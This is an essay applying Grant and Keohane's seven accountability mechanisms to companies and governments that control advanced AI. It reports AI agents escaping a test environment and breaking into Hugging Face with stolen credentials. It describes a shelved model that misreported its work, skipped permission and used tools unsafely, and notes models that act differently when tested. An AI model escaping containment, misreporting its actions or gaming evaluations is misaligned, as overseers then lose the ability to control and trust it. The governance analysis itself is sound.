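# Grant and Keohane's Seven Accountability Mechanisms Applied to Holders of Advanced AI

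## Grant and Keohane's seven mechanisms of accountability

Accountability is a relationship in which some people or organisations have a recognised right to hold others to a set of standards, judge whether they have met them, and impose sanctions if they have not. In a democracy, voters, courts and parliaments hold the government to account. No world electorate can do the same to an international lender, a multinational company or a government whose decisions hurt people abroad. In *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (2005), Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane identified seven mechanisms that already operate in world politics without a world government: hierarchical, supervisory, fiscal, legal, market, peer and public reputational. They had development banks, multinationals, campaigning groups and states in mind. They wrote long before a few companies and governments came to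 control powerful AI systems, but the mechanisms do not depend on what sort of power an organisation has.

### A world without a public

Grant and Keohane began from a contradiction in how people talked about international organisations. Most scholars of international relations thought the World Bank and the World Trade Organization were weak beside the states that ran them. Critics of globalisation thought the same organisations were out of control, and praised states, by contrast, for their democratic accountability.

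Grant and Keohane traced the confusion to the word "accountable". Bank officials thought the non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that campaigned against them answered to nobody, whereas they themselves had bosses who ultimately answered to member states. The campaigners thought the Bank did not answer to the people whose lives its loans changed. Both were right. Agreeing that the world needs "more accountability" would not settle their dispute, because each side would mean something different by it.

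The political theorist Robert Dahl had argued that international organisations cannot be democratic, and many of his readers concluded that they could not be accountable either. In a draft of the same title, written for a New York University seminar, Grant and Keohane (2004) complained that people who reason this way equate accountability with popular control, fail to find it in world politics, and overlook the less democratic checks that operate or could operate there.

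Grant and Keohane object to extending democratic accountability to the whole world because nobody can say who the voters would be. Inside a democracy, the law defines a public that both empowers the government and lives under its decisions, so it has two good reasons to judge the government. The world has no public in the legal sense, because no institution defines a body of people with authority to act globally. It also has no public in the sociological sense, since very few people think of themselves as members of a world community or follow its affairs closely. Grant and Keohane cite the World Values Survey, conducted in 70 countries during the 1990s, in which 15% of respondents identified primarily with their continent or with the world as a whole.

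Grant and Keohane also argue that being affected by a decision is not enough to justify a say in it. If it were, anyone who buys petrol could claim a seat in the deliberations of OPEC, the cartel of oil-exporting states, and anyone affected by world interest rates could claim one at the US Federal Reserve. They therefore judge proposals for a global people's assembly "premature at best".

Without a public, it is hard to settle two questions that democracies answer almost automatically, which are what counts as an abuse of power and who has the right to hold the powerful to account. Grant and Keohane thought the first already had a partial answer. Some standards come from law, including treaties, the charters of international organisations and a few norms, such as the ban on piracy, that bind every state. Others are informal, including widely shared ideas of human rights, democratic principles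 such as the right to a voice, and a growing discomfort with extreme economic inequality. In the late 1990s campaigners attacked Nike over workers in Vietnam and the Dominican Republic who made expensive goods for poor pay in miserable conditions. Nike had not necessarily broken any law, but the campaigners judged it by informal standards, and it had reason to care because its brand depended on its customers' good opinion.

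Most of the article is about the second question, who may judge, and the definition of accountability bears directly on it. Grant and Keohane call whoever has the power in question the power-wielder, and whoever may judge and sanction its use the accountability holder. Their definition implies four conditions. Each party must accept the other's standing, meaning the power-wielder's authority to exercise certain powers and the accountability holder's authority to call it to account. Both must also broadly accept the standards, so a grievance and the means to punish are not enough. Finally, the accountability holder needs information about what the power-wielder did and a sanction it can actually use.

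Accountability exposes two kinds of abuse: the use of power without authority, and decisions that the accountability holder thinks unwise or unjust, even if the person who made them had every right to do so. The second kind makes the concept much broader than law enforcement, because an official can follow all the rules and still lose the job.

### Answering to those who gave the power, or to those who feel it

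Grant and Keohane base two models of accountability on the two main answers in political thought to the question of who may judge the powerful. In the *participation* model, the powerful answer to the people their actions affect, while in the *delegation* model they answer to those who entrusted them with power. Each model has two variants, which differ in how much freedom of judgement the powerful have.

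The case for participation is that people know and care about their own interests better than anyone else does and deserve equal treatment, so everyone should have an equal say in collective decisions. In **direct democracy**, the purest variant, officials do what the people instruct them to do. A large country cannot run itself by public meeting, so the nearest approximation has large assemblies whose members resemble their constituents, along with referendums, short terms and frequent elections. The **populist** variant gives a leader far more discretion. People entrust a leader or party to speak for them against "special interests", then use elections to judge the leader's results.

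In the delegation model, by contrast, power is legitimate only when those who delegate it consent, and they always delegate it for a purpose. Officials abuse power when they breach that trust by exceeding their authority or using it for some other purpose. Those who delegate need not be the whole people; they might be a legislature, a board or a group of governments. The model gives representation an advantage over direct democracy that defenders of representation seldom mention. When a few named people hold office, everyone knows whom to blame, and the public can judge a decision without having taken part in it.

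In the **principal and agent** variant, which Grant and Keohane borrow from the economics of employment, the official is an employee who should carry out the principal's wishes, and any departure from them is a failure. In the **trustee** variant, officials should use their own judgement, and they may defend an unpopular decision by showing that it was within the office's powers and served its purposes. Judges are the clearest case. A judge who simply did what the appointing government wanted would be a bad judge, because part of the job is to resist when that government wants the law bent.

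These distinctions can seem academic in a working democracy, where the people who delegate power are almost always the people who live with the results. An election lets them review how their delegates used that power and judge the results. When power is exercised across borders, the two groups are usually different. Grant and Keohane's main example is the World Bank.

Governments created the World Bank, fund it and underwrite its credit. Votes on its executive board are weighted, so the major financial powers control it. Grant and Keohane mention Joseph Stiglitz, the Bank's chief economist, who badly antagonised the US government and had to leave. They write that this is appropriate under the delegation model, because the people who supply the money and the mandate do not have to put up with an official who works against them. Yet in 2000 the Bank itself described the "empowerment" of poor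 people as a way to make public institutions answer to them. By that logic, the Bank should also answer to a farmer whose valley is flooded by a dam it financed. The farmer and the US Treasury Secretary will often want different things. The International Monetary Fund, which lends to governments in financial trouble, faces the same conflict. Those whose money it lends want it to take only reasonable risks, so it demands economic reforms from borrowers. The people who live through the reforms then hold the Fund responsible for the damage.

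Keohane's *Accountability in World Politics* (2006) later gave the two directions simpler names. Internal accountability is accountability to those who created and support an organisation, and external accountability is accountability to outsiders whom its actions affect. The Bank has plenty of internal accountability but little external accountability. Keohane therefore thought it was misplaced to call such bodies "unaccountable", and that the question was to whom they are accountable. He thought external accountability mattered most morally, but he did not expect much of it at the Bank, because rich states will not provide money without substantial control over how the Bank spends it, and preaching global democracy to them would change nothing.

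But the delegation model doesn't cover power that nobody delegated, and this matters for AI. Grant and Keohane observed that, of the organisations they considered, only international organisations had been explicitly authorised to act in the world, in their case by states. Nobody representing the world's population ever authorised a multinational company, an NGO or a state to act beyond its home country. Someone who looks only for broken delegations will therefore find nothing wrong with any of them, while someone who insists on full participation will find fault with all of them and have no workable remedy. Grant and Keohane advised using both models and asking which mechanisms are available in each case.

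### The seven mechanisms

Grant and Keohane set out the mechanisms in a table, reproduced here in slightly plainer words.

| Mechanism | Accountability holder | Power-wielder | Cost to the power-wielder | Authors' example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Leaders of an organisation | Subordinate official | Lost career opportunities | Authority of the UN Secretary-General |
| Supervisory | States | Multilateral organisation and its head | Limits on its freedom to act; loss of office | Executive boards of the World Bank and IMF |
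| Fiscal | Funding agencies | The agency they fund | Budget restrictions | Withholding of UN dues |
| Legal | Courts | Individual official or agency | Anything from reduced authority to criminal penalties | International Criminal Court |
| Market | Shareholders, bondholders and consumers | Firm or government | Loss of capital, or dearer capital | Refusal of capital markets to finance developing countries' governments during world financial crises |
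| Peer | Peer organisations | Organisations and their leaders | Damaged ties, and so less support from others | A marine certification body's verdict in the dispute between Greenpeace and Shell |
| Public reputational | Peers and the wider public | Individual or agency | Loss of reputation, prestige and self-esteem | Effect of unilateral action on US "soft power" |

The first four mechanisms rest mainly on delegation. Hierarchical accountability works inside an organisation, where superiors can dismiss subordinates, narrow their tasks or change their pay. Supervisory accountability works between organisations, when one acts as principal and the other as its agent. Fiscal accountability gives funders the right to demand reports and the power to cut off funding. The English Parliament gained much of its strength this way in the seventeenth century. Legal accountability requires power-wielders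 to justify their actions in court under formal rules. Grant and Keohane treat it as a narrow version of the trustee idea, because a court judges only whether officials obeyed the law, not whether they governed well.

Market, peer and public reputational accountability rest on a thin form of participation, in which the participants are whoever is in a position to react. For Grant and Keohane, market accountability is to actual investors and consumers, not to an abstract force called "the market". Investors can stop lending to a country whose policies they dislike, or charge it more interest, and consumers can stop buying. But the people with this influence may not be the people who suffer from the policy. Keohane conceded that the rich control financial markets almost by definition, and that even consumer pressure makes companies answer to a transnational middle class more than to the poor.

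In the peer example, the power-wielder is the environmental group Greenpeace, not the oil company Shell. In 1995 Greenpeace campaigned to stop Shell from disposing of an oil installation, the Brent Spar, in the North Sea, and alleged that it contained 5,000 tons of oil. The campaign badly damaged Shell's reputation. Greenpeace later had to admit that it had greatly overestimated the amount, and an independent marine certification body broadly confirmed Shell's figures. Greenpeace answered for its conduct by losing credibility with the press, other campaigning groups and donors.

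Reputation plays a part in all seven mechanisms, since courts, funders and superiors all take it into account. Grant and Keohane list it separately to cover cases in which a widely known reputation provides accountability even when no other mechanism is available. Their example is the damage the United States did to its "soft power", meaning a country's ability to shape what others want, by acting alone.

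Grant and Keohane also warn against applying the categories too rigidly. Legal accountability is partly participatory wherever ordinary citizens can sue the powerful, and several mechanisms tend to operate at once. A company with a bad reputation, for instance, is likely to lose customers too. The seven are best read as different ways of penalizing misconduct, each controlled by a different group of people.

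### From eight mechanisms to seven

That reading fits the list's origin. In *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force* (2003), Keohane had sorted accountability by its sanctions, because he thought that demands for answers achieve little without sanctions and that kinds of punishment are easier to tell apart than channels of information. He drew eight mechanisms from contemporary democracies: hierarchical, supervisory, electoral, fiscal, legal, market, participatory and public reputational. He then applied them to the United Nations Security Council. Three had little effect there, because no court reviewed the Council's acts, financial markets had no significant influence over it, and no voters elected it.

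Two years later, Grant and Keohane left out electoral accountability, explaining in a footnote that elections were "not relevant to contemporary global institutions". That reason is sound for the World Bank, whose leaders face no electorate. It is weaker for a government, which may well face voters at home, and in the same article they call elections the principal means by which ordinary people influence policy. But voters at home cannot be relied on to protect foreigners. Grant and Keohane write that even democratic governments favour their own citizens over outsiders, and that the mechanisms that make them responsive at home can work against people abroad.

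The other changes attracted less notice but affect how the list applies to companies. In 2003 Keohane's "participatory" accountability meant answering to co-workers, clients or fellow professionals who see the work at first hand. By 2005 it had become "peer" accountability, in which organisations judge one another. Keohane's 2003 examples of supervisory accountability were legislatures overseeing governments and boards of directors overseeing firms, but in the 2005 table states supervise multilateral organisations. The 2003 version is therefore clearer about where a company's board belongs.

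### Who holds advanced AI

A holder of advanced AI is a government, company or international body that controls the most capable AI models or decides how people may use them. Companies dominate this group. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, industry produced 87 of 2025's notable AI models, or 91.6% of the total, while universities working alone produced one. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, released 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. The research group Epoch AI picks the "notable" models by hand, so the figures show a pattern rather than a full count. The survey's chart of 2025's leading developers includes companies, universities and a nonprofit, but no government or international body.

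Governments can hold advanced AI without building it. On 12 June 2026 the American AI company Anthropic said it would switch off its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every user, after the US government, citing national security, ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals (AsiaOne, *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*, 2026). Two weeks later OpenAI said it was limiting the release of a new model at the administration's request, and within hours Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model (AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, 2026). Digital Journal's *OpenAI to launch new model after US freeze* (2026) gives 9 July as the date of the OpenAI model's public launch. For some weeks, officials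 in Washington were deciding who could use models that private companies had built, and that is enough to make the US government a holder.

The June order raised the World Bank problem again. In *The Moonshot* (2026), a commentary written that weekend, Leicht argues that the administration was worried about domestic cybersecurity and used export controls because they were the strongest tool available. On this account, America's allies lost a leading AI model as a side effect, and nobody in the administration seriously considered the consequences for them. If that is right, the people abroad who lost access were in much the same position as the farmer in the flooded valley. They had delegated no power to the US government, so under the delegation model it owed them no explanation. Under the participation model, they had a good claim to hold it accountable but no institution to hear that claim.

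International bodies that hold frontier AI, meaning models at the leading edge of capability, so far exist only as proposals. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) sketched four possible institutions, including a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would spread access to the most advanced systems. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work in progress, weighs the case for a joint project to build artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. In Europe the favourite template is CERN, the particle physics laboratory that a group of states founded by treaty. Science Business' *The European Commission is playing with words*, an opinion piece, criticizes the Commission for borrowing the name for initiatives that bear little resemblance to the original.

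The table fits holders of advanced AI awkwardly. The examples in its first three rows are the United Nations, the World Bank and the IMF, and no organisation of that type holds frontier AI. Companies build nearly all of it, yet the table lists firms as power-wielders only in the row for markets. The other mechanisms may still apply to AI companies, since Keohane's *Complex accountability and power in global governance* (2008) later applied all seven to multinational corporations.

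## How accountability differs from other limits on power

Whether the seven mechanisms work on an AI company depends on what counts as accountability, which Grant and Keohane define narrowly. A rival, a hostile government or a shortage of money can stop a powerful organisation from doing harm without anyone holding it to account. Several proposed limits on advanced AI work the same way.

### The four conditions

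Grant and Keohane's definition of accountability requires a recognised accountability holder, a standard, information about conduct, and a usable sanction. A blackmailer has information and an effective sanction, but he does not hold his victim to account because he has no recognised right to judge.

Any one of the four elements of accountability can be missing while the other three are present. Suppose two governments sign a treaty limiting the size of AI models, one openly breaks it, and the other sabotages the offender's data centre. Both have accepted the standard, the breach is public, and the punishment does real harm. But the treaty gives neither government the right to punish the other, so there is no recognised accountability holder.

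The standard can be missing too. A parliament might have the power to summon the head of an AI company, obtain every document and impose a fine, and still fail to hold the company accountable because nobody agrees how much risk a new model should be allowed to pose. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, argues that accountability mainly serves to check whether people have complied with principles that society has already settled, and that it cannot supply those principles. But he thinks that making developers explain themselves can expose the worst conduct in the meantime and be a first step towards proper rules.

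Courts in some American states have run into the third problem, missing information. They use COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Rost (2026) recounts in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that the Wisconsin Supreme Court could not verify the program's method because the developer kept it as a trade secret. The court had authority, legal standards and the power to restrict the program, and it used that power to require written warnings and bar judges from letting the score decide a sentence. Forcing the developer to disclose the method would solve most of that problem. Disclosure would do less for frontier AI, because recent models can detect testing and change their behaviour, and Rost argues that even full access to a model's inner workings and training records does not solve this.

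Finally, the accountability holder may have no usable sanction. A small country whose citizens are harmed by a foreign AI model could have a recognised claim, a clear standard and good evidence, but no way to penalise the company or its government. Rubenstein (2007), in *Accountability in an unequal world*, starts from the problem that if accountability requires sanctions, the weak cannot hold the strong to account. Since inequality will not disappear soon, she looks for second-best forms of accountability that deliver some of the same benefits.

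A mechanism *reaches* a holder of advanced AI when all four conditions hold, partly reaches it when only some hold, and does not reach it when none hold. Partial reach can mean that one, two or three conditions fail, so the label is not much use without the names of those that fail.

### Checks, force and bargaining

Grant and Keohane illustrate the difference between accountability and checks and balances with two powers in the US Constitution. A president can veto a bill simply because they dislike it. The veto is a check because it requires several actors with different interests to cooperate before a decision has any authority. Impeachment is an accountability mechanism, in which Congress charges an official with past misconduct, tries the case and can remove the official from office.

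Accountability always operates after the act, but it can affect behaviour beforehand, because an official who expects impeachment may behave better. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* makes the same point about timing, and allows that policy-makers often anticipate being held to account. So a limit that changes behaviour in advance is not necessarily a check. It is a form of accountability if someone judges past conduct, and a check if someone only has to agree to future conduct.

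Politicians often describe the unilateral use of force as "holding someone accountable", but Grant and Keohane reject this description. In the classical European balance of power, states could bind themselves by treaty, but if one broke its word, the others could rely only on their own power to respond. Although coercion constrained these states, they were not accountable in any meaningful sense.

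A *negotiation constraint* is a gentler limit that arises when an actor has to compromise because it needs other people's agreement. Nineteenth-century governments often got less than they wanted in tariff negotiations, but this wasn't accountability, because they had accepted no prior obligations. The World Trade Organization gave its members rules they had agreed to and a procedure for judging breaches, though members still bargained. In world trade talks, poor countries condemned rich countries' farm subsidies by the rich countries' own free-trade standards and refused to sign a deal without concessions. Grant and Keohane classify the condemnation as accountability and the refusal as a negotiation constraint.

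Grant and Keohane wanted to restrain abuses of power by whatever means work, so they did not regard the other limits as inferior to accountability. They judged that negotiation constraints matter more than accountability for relatively powerful states. These constraints weaken as a state becomes more powerful, because it needs others' agreement less on any given issue.

### Bovens's forum

Writers on AI, including Rost, often start from a different definition. Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, set it out in his 2007 article *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which might be a parliament, a court, an audit office, a superior or even a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

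Bovens's definition of accountability and Grant and Keohane's agree on most cases. Both require some possible penalty, so openness alone is not enough. Bovens prefers the word "consequences" because many ombudsmen, who investigate complaints against public bodies, get results without being able to formally punish anyone. He also centres his definition on the duty to explain, while Grant and Keohane centre theirs on the right to judge. That difference matters for customers, who can punish a company without asking it to explain itself.

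The sharpest disagreement is over whether a veto is a form of accountability. Bovens says that accountability is retrospective but lists a forum's use of its veto among the possible consequences, whereas Grant and Keohane classify the veto as a check. Lindberg, who counted well over 100 subtypes and usages of "accountability" in the literature, complains that defining it in terms of actors and forums blurs the line between accountability and other constraints on power. This is a little unfair to Bovens, who expressly says that orders, laws and financial incentives can control people without making them account for anything. But the complaint is partly justified for vetoes, as a licence for AI models illustrates.

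### Four limits on AI

Suppose a law barred companies from releasing a frontier model until a regulator approved it. This approval would be a **check**, because the company would need someone else's consent before acting. A check may be what is needed if a model could do irreversible harm, since no later judgement would undo it. But if the law required nothing more, a company could get approval and behave recklessly the next day without having to answer to anyone for it.

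Licensing becomes accountability when the regulator can punish a company for what it has already done, for instance by revoking its licence or by refusing one because the company hid its test results. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI by early 2025. Manufacturers need its authorisation before they sell a device and must report problems afterwards, and the agency can demand new labels, recall the device or withdraw the authorisation. Rost rates accountability under this system as strong. The approval process gives the agency information, and its later powers let it impose sanctions. None of those devices used generative AI, so the FDA's success may not carry over to frontier models.

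Whether an export control is a form of accountability depends on whom it affects. In 2022, the United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. For a Chinese AI laboratory, this is economic coercion, because the laboratory has not accepted an American right to judge it and the restrictions apply regardless of its safety practices. For an American chip company, the same rule creates legal accountability, since a court can punish it for shipping chips without permission. Withholding chips could also be a sanction against a foreign laboratory if its government had signed an AI safety agreement that specified this penalty for violations.

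In September 2026 OpenAI voluntarily stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, first reported the decision in the *Wall Street Journal*, with an explanation from Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. In internal tests the model had done worse than its predecessor at being honest with users about what it had and had not done, and at asking permission before going ahead with tasks. It sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI then confirmed the decision publicly, and Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, quoted Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

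*OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled a model that fell short of its own standards. The company also ran the tests and made the decision, so this was **self-restraint**. The people who built the model may have answered to their managers, which is accountability inside the company, but OpenAI as a whole answered to nobody when it shelved the model. Jain did explain the decision to a journalist, and Bovens counts journalists as possible forums. But Bovens also requires that the actor be obliged to explain, and OpenAI chose what to disclose.

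Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a readiness to behave responsibly and openly, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement in which somebody else can call you to account. OpenAI's decision to shelve a nearly finished product is decent evidence of the virtue. It would be evidence of a mechanism only if OpenAI held back because it feared lawsuits, regulators or the loss of customers. That is possible, after a summer of reports about AI systems going rogue, but outsiders can't tell the motive from the decision alone.

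The US senator Chris Van Hollen welcomed OpenAI's decision to scrap the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, but wrote that without mandatory safety and testing standards "we're just trusting the AI giants to do the right thing". *OpenAI Scraps Rollout of New Model over Safety Concerns* (lamplighter, 2026), a post on the Drudge Retort news site, reproduced his statement. He had earlier asked OpenAI to reconsider releasing a previous model, GPT-6 Astra, and was still waiting for answers to his questions. Restraint of this kind lasts only as long as the people in charge want it to, and Grant and Keohane thought that the powerful "certainly cannot be expected to hold themselves accountable".

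The last case is a promise to slow down if rivals do. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic joined calls for slower AI development, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A company that offers to slow down only if its competitors do is **bargaining**. Nobody can accuse it of breaking its promise while its competitors keep up their pace, because its condition has not been met.

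In Grant and Keohane's examples, a powerful actor can't do what it wants because it needs other people's agreement. When a company promises to hold back only if its rivals do, the need for agreement instead stops it from holding back. The promise restrains nobody until there is a deal, and a single rival that refuses releases everyone else. If the companies agreed on a definite standard, let one another inspect their compliance and set a penalty for cheating, they would have built a form of peer accountability, much as trading states did when they moved from bargaining over tariffs to common rules.

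### Is market or reputational pressure accountability at all?

These distinctions cause trouble for Grant and Keohane's own list. Two of their seven mechanisms, market and public reputational, look rather like bargaining. A critic could argue as follows:

1. Accountability exists only where people generally recognise both the accountability holder's right to judge and the standard it applies.
2. Customers, lenders and the public need no such right. They can stop buying, stop lending or think badly of a company whenever they like.
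3. They share no agreed standard either. One customer leaves over a safety scandal, another over the price and a third because a friend recommended something else.
4. So market and reputational pressure fails two of the four conditions.
5. It therefore constrains power without holding anyone to account, and it belongs with negotiation constraints, off the list.

Grant and Keohane supply some of the critic's best evidence. They write that consumers may refuse products from companies with bad labour practices "as well as from companies with inferior or costly products". But a company that loses a sale to a cheaper rival has not answered for anything. Their example of market accountability, in which capital markets refused to finance developing countries during world financial crises, has a similar problem, because lenders in a panic can cut off well-run governments along with badly run ones.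 They also find no clear mechanisms of accountability in informal networks of regulators from different countries, arguing that accountability requires a public standard. If that rules out the regulators, it is hard to see why customers' choices should count as accountability.

Bovens's definition makes it harder to count market pressure as accountability. It requires a forum that can question the actor, and a customer who quietly cancels a subscription has asked nothing. Bovens also treats it as an empirical question whether interest groups and citizens' panels are full accountability mechanisms, because they often cannot judge or sanction an organisation and are not always a clearly defined body to which it could report.

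A looser definition of accountability would let all seven mechanisms qualify. MacDonald (2018), in *Accountability in Global Economic Governance*, finds that many accounts share a common core, a relationship that entitles one actor to question, direct, sanction *or* constrain another. She includes market and reputational pressure among the usual means by which investors and consumers hold companies to account. But if the power to constrain is enough, it is hard to say why a veto or an export ban is not accountability too, and the definition no longer separates accountability from other limits on power.

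A better reply is to keep the definition and dispute the second and third premises, which are true of some markets and false of others. Standards do not have to be laws, as the campaign against Nike showed, and Grant and Keohane point out that companies adopt codes of conduct to protect their reputation and market share. A company that publishes such a code publicly accepts a standard, and can hardly deny that outsiders may ask whether it has met it. If buyers then leave because the company broke the code, they are punishing a breach of an accepted standard, which is more like impeachment than like haggling over a tariff.

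Rubenstein's second-best forms of accountability help answer the question of who may judge. In one of them, *surrogate accountability*, a third party acts for people who are too weak to impose sanctions themselves. Customers in rich countries who boycott a company over its treatment of poor workers are doing roughly this. MacDonald notes that surrogates may have no mandate from the people they speak for and may have different interests. These are reasons to call surrogate accountability incomplete, but it is still a form of accountability.

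The objection therefore defeats the broad claim that markets hold companies accountable, but not the narrower claim that they sometimes do. Market accountability does not reach an AI company at all if customers leave for a cheaper or better model, because losing a sale is not a sanction unless customers are punishing a failing. It reaches the company partly if customers or the public punish conduct they dislike, but the company has never accepted their standard or their right to apply it. It reaches the company fully only if the company has accepted a standard, people with a recognised claim to judge the company have enough information to know whether it has complied, and the loss is large enough to hurt.

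Few cases will earn the top rating. The most obvious accepted standard is the leading AI companies' voluntary safety commitments. Rost compares six arrangements and describes these commitments as the weakest design, but also as the one that governs the most capable systems. Because the companies wrote the commitments, customers who rely on them are applying a standard that the company can rewrite.

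## Hierarchical accountability, from staff up to boards, founders and trusts

By taking a job, an employee accepts a manager's right to set standards, ask what happened and punish failure, so people inside an organisation don't have to argue about who may judge whom. This is why hierarchical accountability meets the four conditions much more easily than pressure from customers or the public does.

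Hierarchical accountability is weak at the top. *On Accountability and Hierarchy*, a study of bureaucracies, starts from the problem that nobody in a hierarchy can review or replace their own superiors. In an AI company, a few people near the top decide whether to train a larger model or release a risky one, so it matters who can dismiss them and whether the dismissal would last.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

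In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a large group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated at OpenAI's request and published a detailed report in late August. About a month later OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation, Mikita Balesni had also worked on it, and Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

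OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three fired researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reported for the Associated Press by Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, the company cited a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics, and did not link the firings to METR or the break-in.

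The researchers gave a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. Korbak added that talking to METR had been his job. Wang said the company's complaint was that she had accessed an executive's email. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that she had that access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to human monitoring. According to the letter, he did this in discussion with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive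 details from what he shared.

Outsiders can't settle who is right. The letter is detailed enough for OpenAI to contradict point by point, and its public reply did not. But an employer may have good reasons to keep a personnel file private, and the three are not neutral about their own conduct.

Nobody disputes the sanction, which took effect at once, but the two sides disagree about the standard behind it. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while Korbak and his colleagues say the investigation had no precedent and the company was writing the rules as it went along. If they are right, OpenAI punished Korbak for breaking a rule that did not yet exist. They also heard rumours of an allegation about a shared board-level memo, which they say OpenAI never raised with them, so they had no chance to answer it. That would be a serious defect under Bovens's definition of accountability, in which the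 actor gets to explain its conduct. The three were subject to full hierarchical accountability if OpenAI's account is correct, but only partial accountability if theirs is.

Dismissals also affect what boards and outside evaluators hear. They rely on safety staff to tell them when something is wrong, and Korbak and colleagues say the firings have made their former coworkers afraid to speak. They are the only source for this claim, and nobody has measured the effect. If they are right, it would be a marked change, since 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that at the end of October twenty House Democrats asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to protect whistleblowers. Their letter doesn't bind the company.

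*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes an AI equivalent of the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to stop production without being punished. Companies would make a written record of every consequential decision before acting on it, naming the person who decided and including any objections. An outside supervisor would see the objectors' names but the public would not, so junior employees could object safely. This protection depends on the supervisor. A company could start publishing records soon, but as long as it keeps the objectors' names itself, it can still punish them. The paper concedes that a record alone provides only "answerability", because someone must also have the power to act on it.

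AI agents are taking over some of the work of subordinates, but a hierarchy has no real sanction for them. The penalty Grant and Keohane list for this mechanism, the loss of career opportunities, deters only people who have careers. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, no human directed the individual steps of the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Engineers had noticed some unauthorised traffic in May, but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Shutting such agents down may prevent a repeat, but it holds nobody to account. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want a named person to answer for every standing instruction that an agent carries out.

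### The chief executive who came back

One level up, the board can dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's board tried this on Friday 17 November 2023. The nonprofit's directors, who then controlled the company, removed Altman, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (quoted in Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). They explained little else. OpenAI's chief operating officer then told employees in a memo that the firing had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's financial, business, safety or security practices (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

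The directors had a case for removing Altman. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. In May 2026 Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified under oath that Altman had once wrongly told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a model to bypass an internal safety board. She was testifying in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, who runs a competing AI company, but she had helped to bring Altman back in 2023.

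A board learns most of what it knows about a company from the chief executive it is supposed to judge. A lack of candour is therefore a more serious charge than it sounds, because a misled board with a clear standard and a severe sanction may still never find out that it should use them.

Altman's dismissal lasted five days. By Sunday, Microsoft and the investment firms Thrive Capital and Tiger Global were working to reinstate him and replace the board, according to Fortune (2023). Anonymous sources described a plan to threaten lawsuits and withhold the computing power OpenAI depended on. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that by the end of Monday, 747 of 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the three holdout directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit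 unless the board resigns* (2023) lists Murati among the staff who protested publicly that day. The board had made her interim chief executive three days earlier and had already replaced her. Altman returned under a restructured board, and Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet* found the company almost unchanged ten days after the firing, apart from the new board and a promise to investigate.

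The directors had a recognised right to dismiss Altman and used it, but the dismissal did not last because people with no formal say in the matter could do the company more damage than the board could withstand. Grant and Keohane write that "Those who would hold power-wielders to account need power themselves", and these directors had legal authority but almost no support. Hierarchical accountability therefore constrained Altman only partly.

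The revolt was a negotiation constraint, not hierarchical accountability running upwards. Nobody had given staff or investors the right to judge the directors, but they refused to go on cooperating, and the board could not run OpenAI without them. The number of people refusing mattered a great deal, since OpenAI could not do without 97% of its workforce in 2023 but could do without three safety researchers in 2026.

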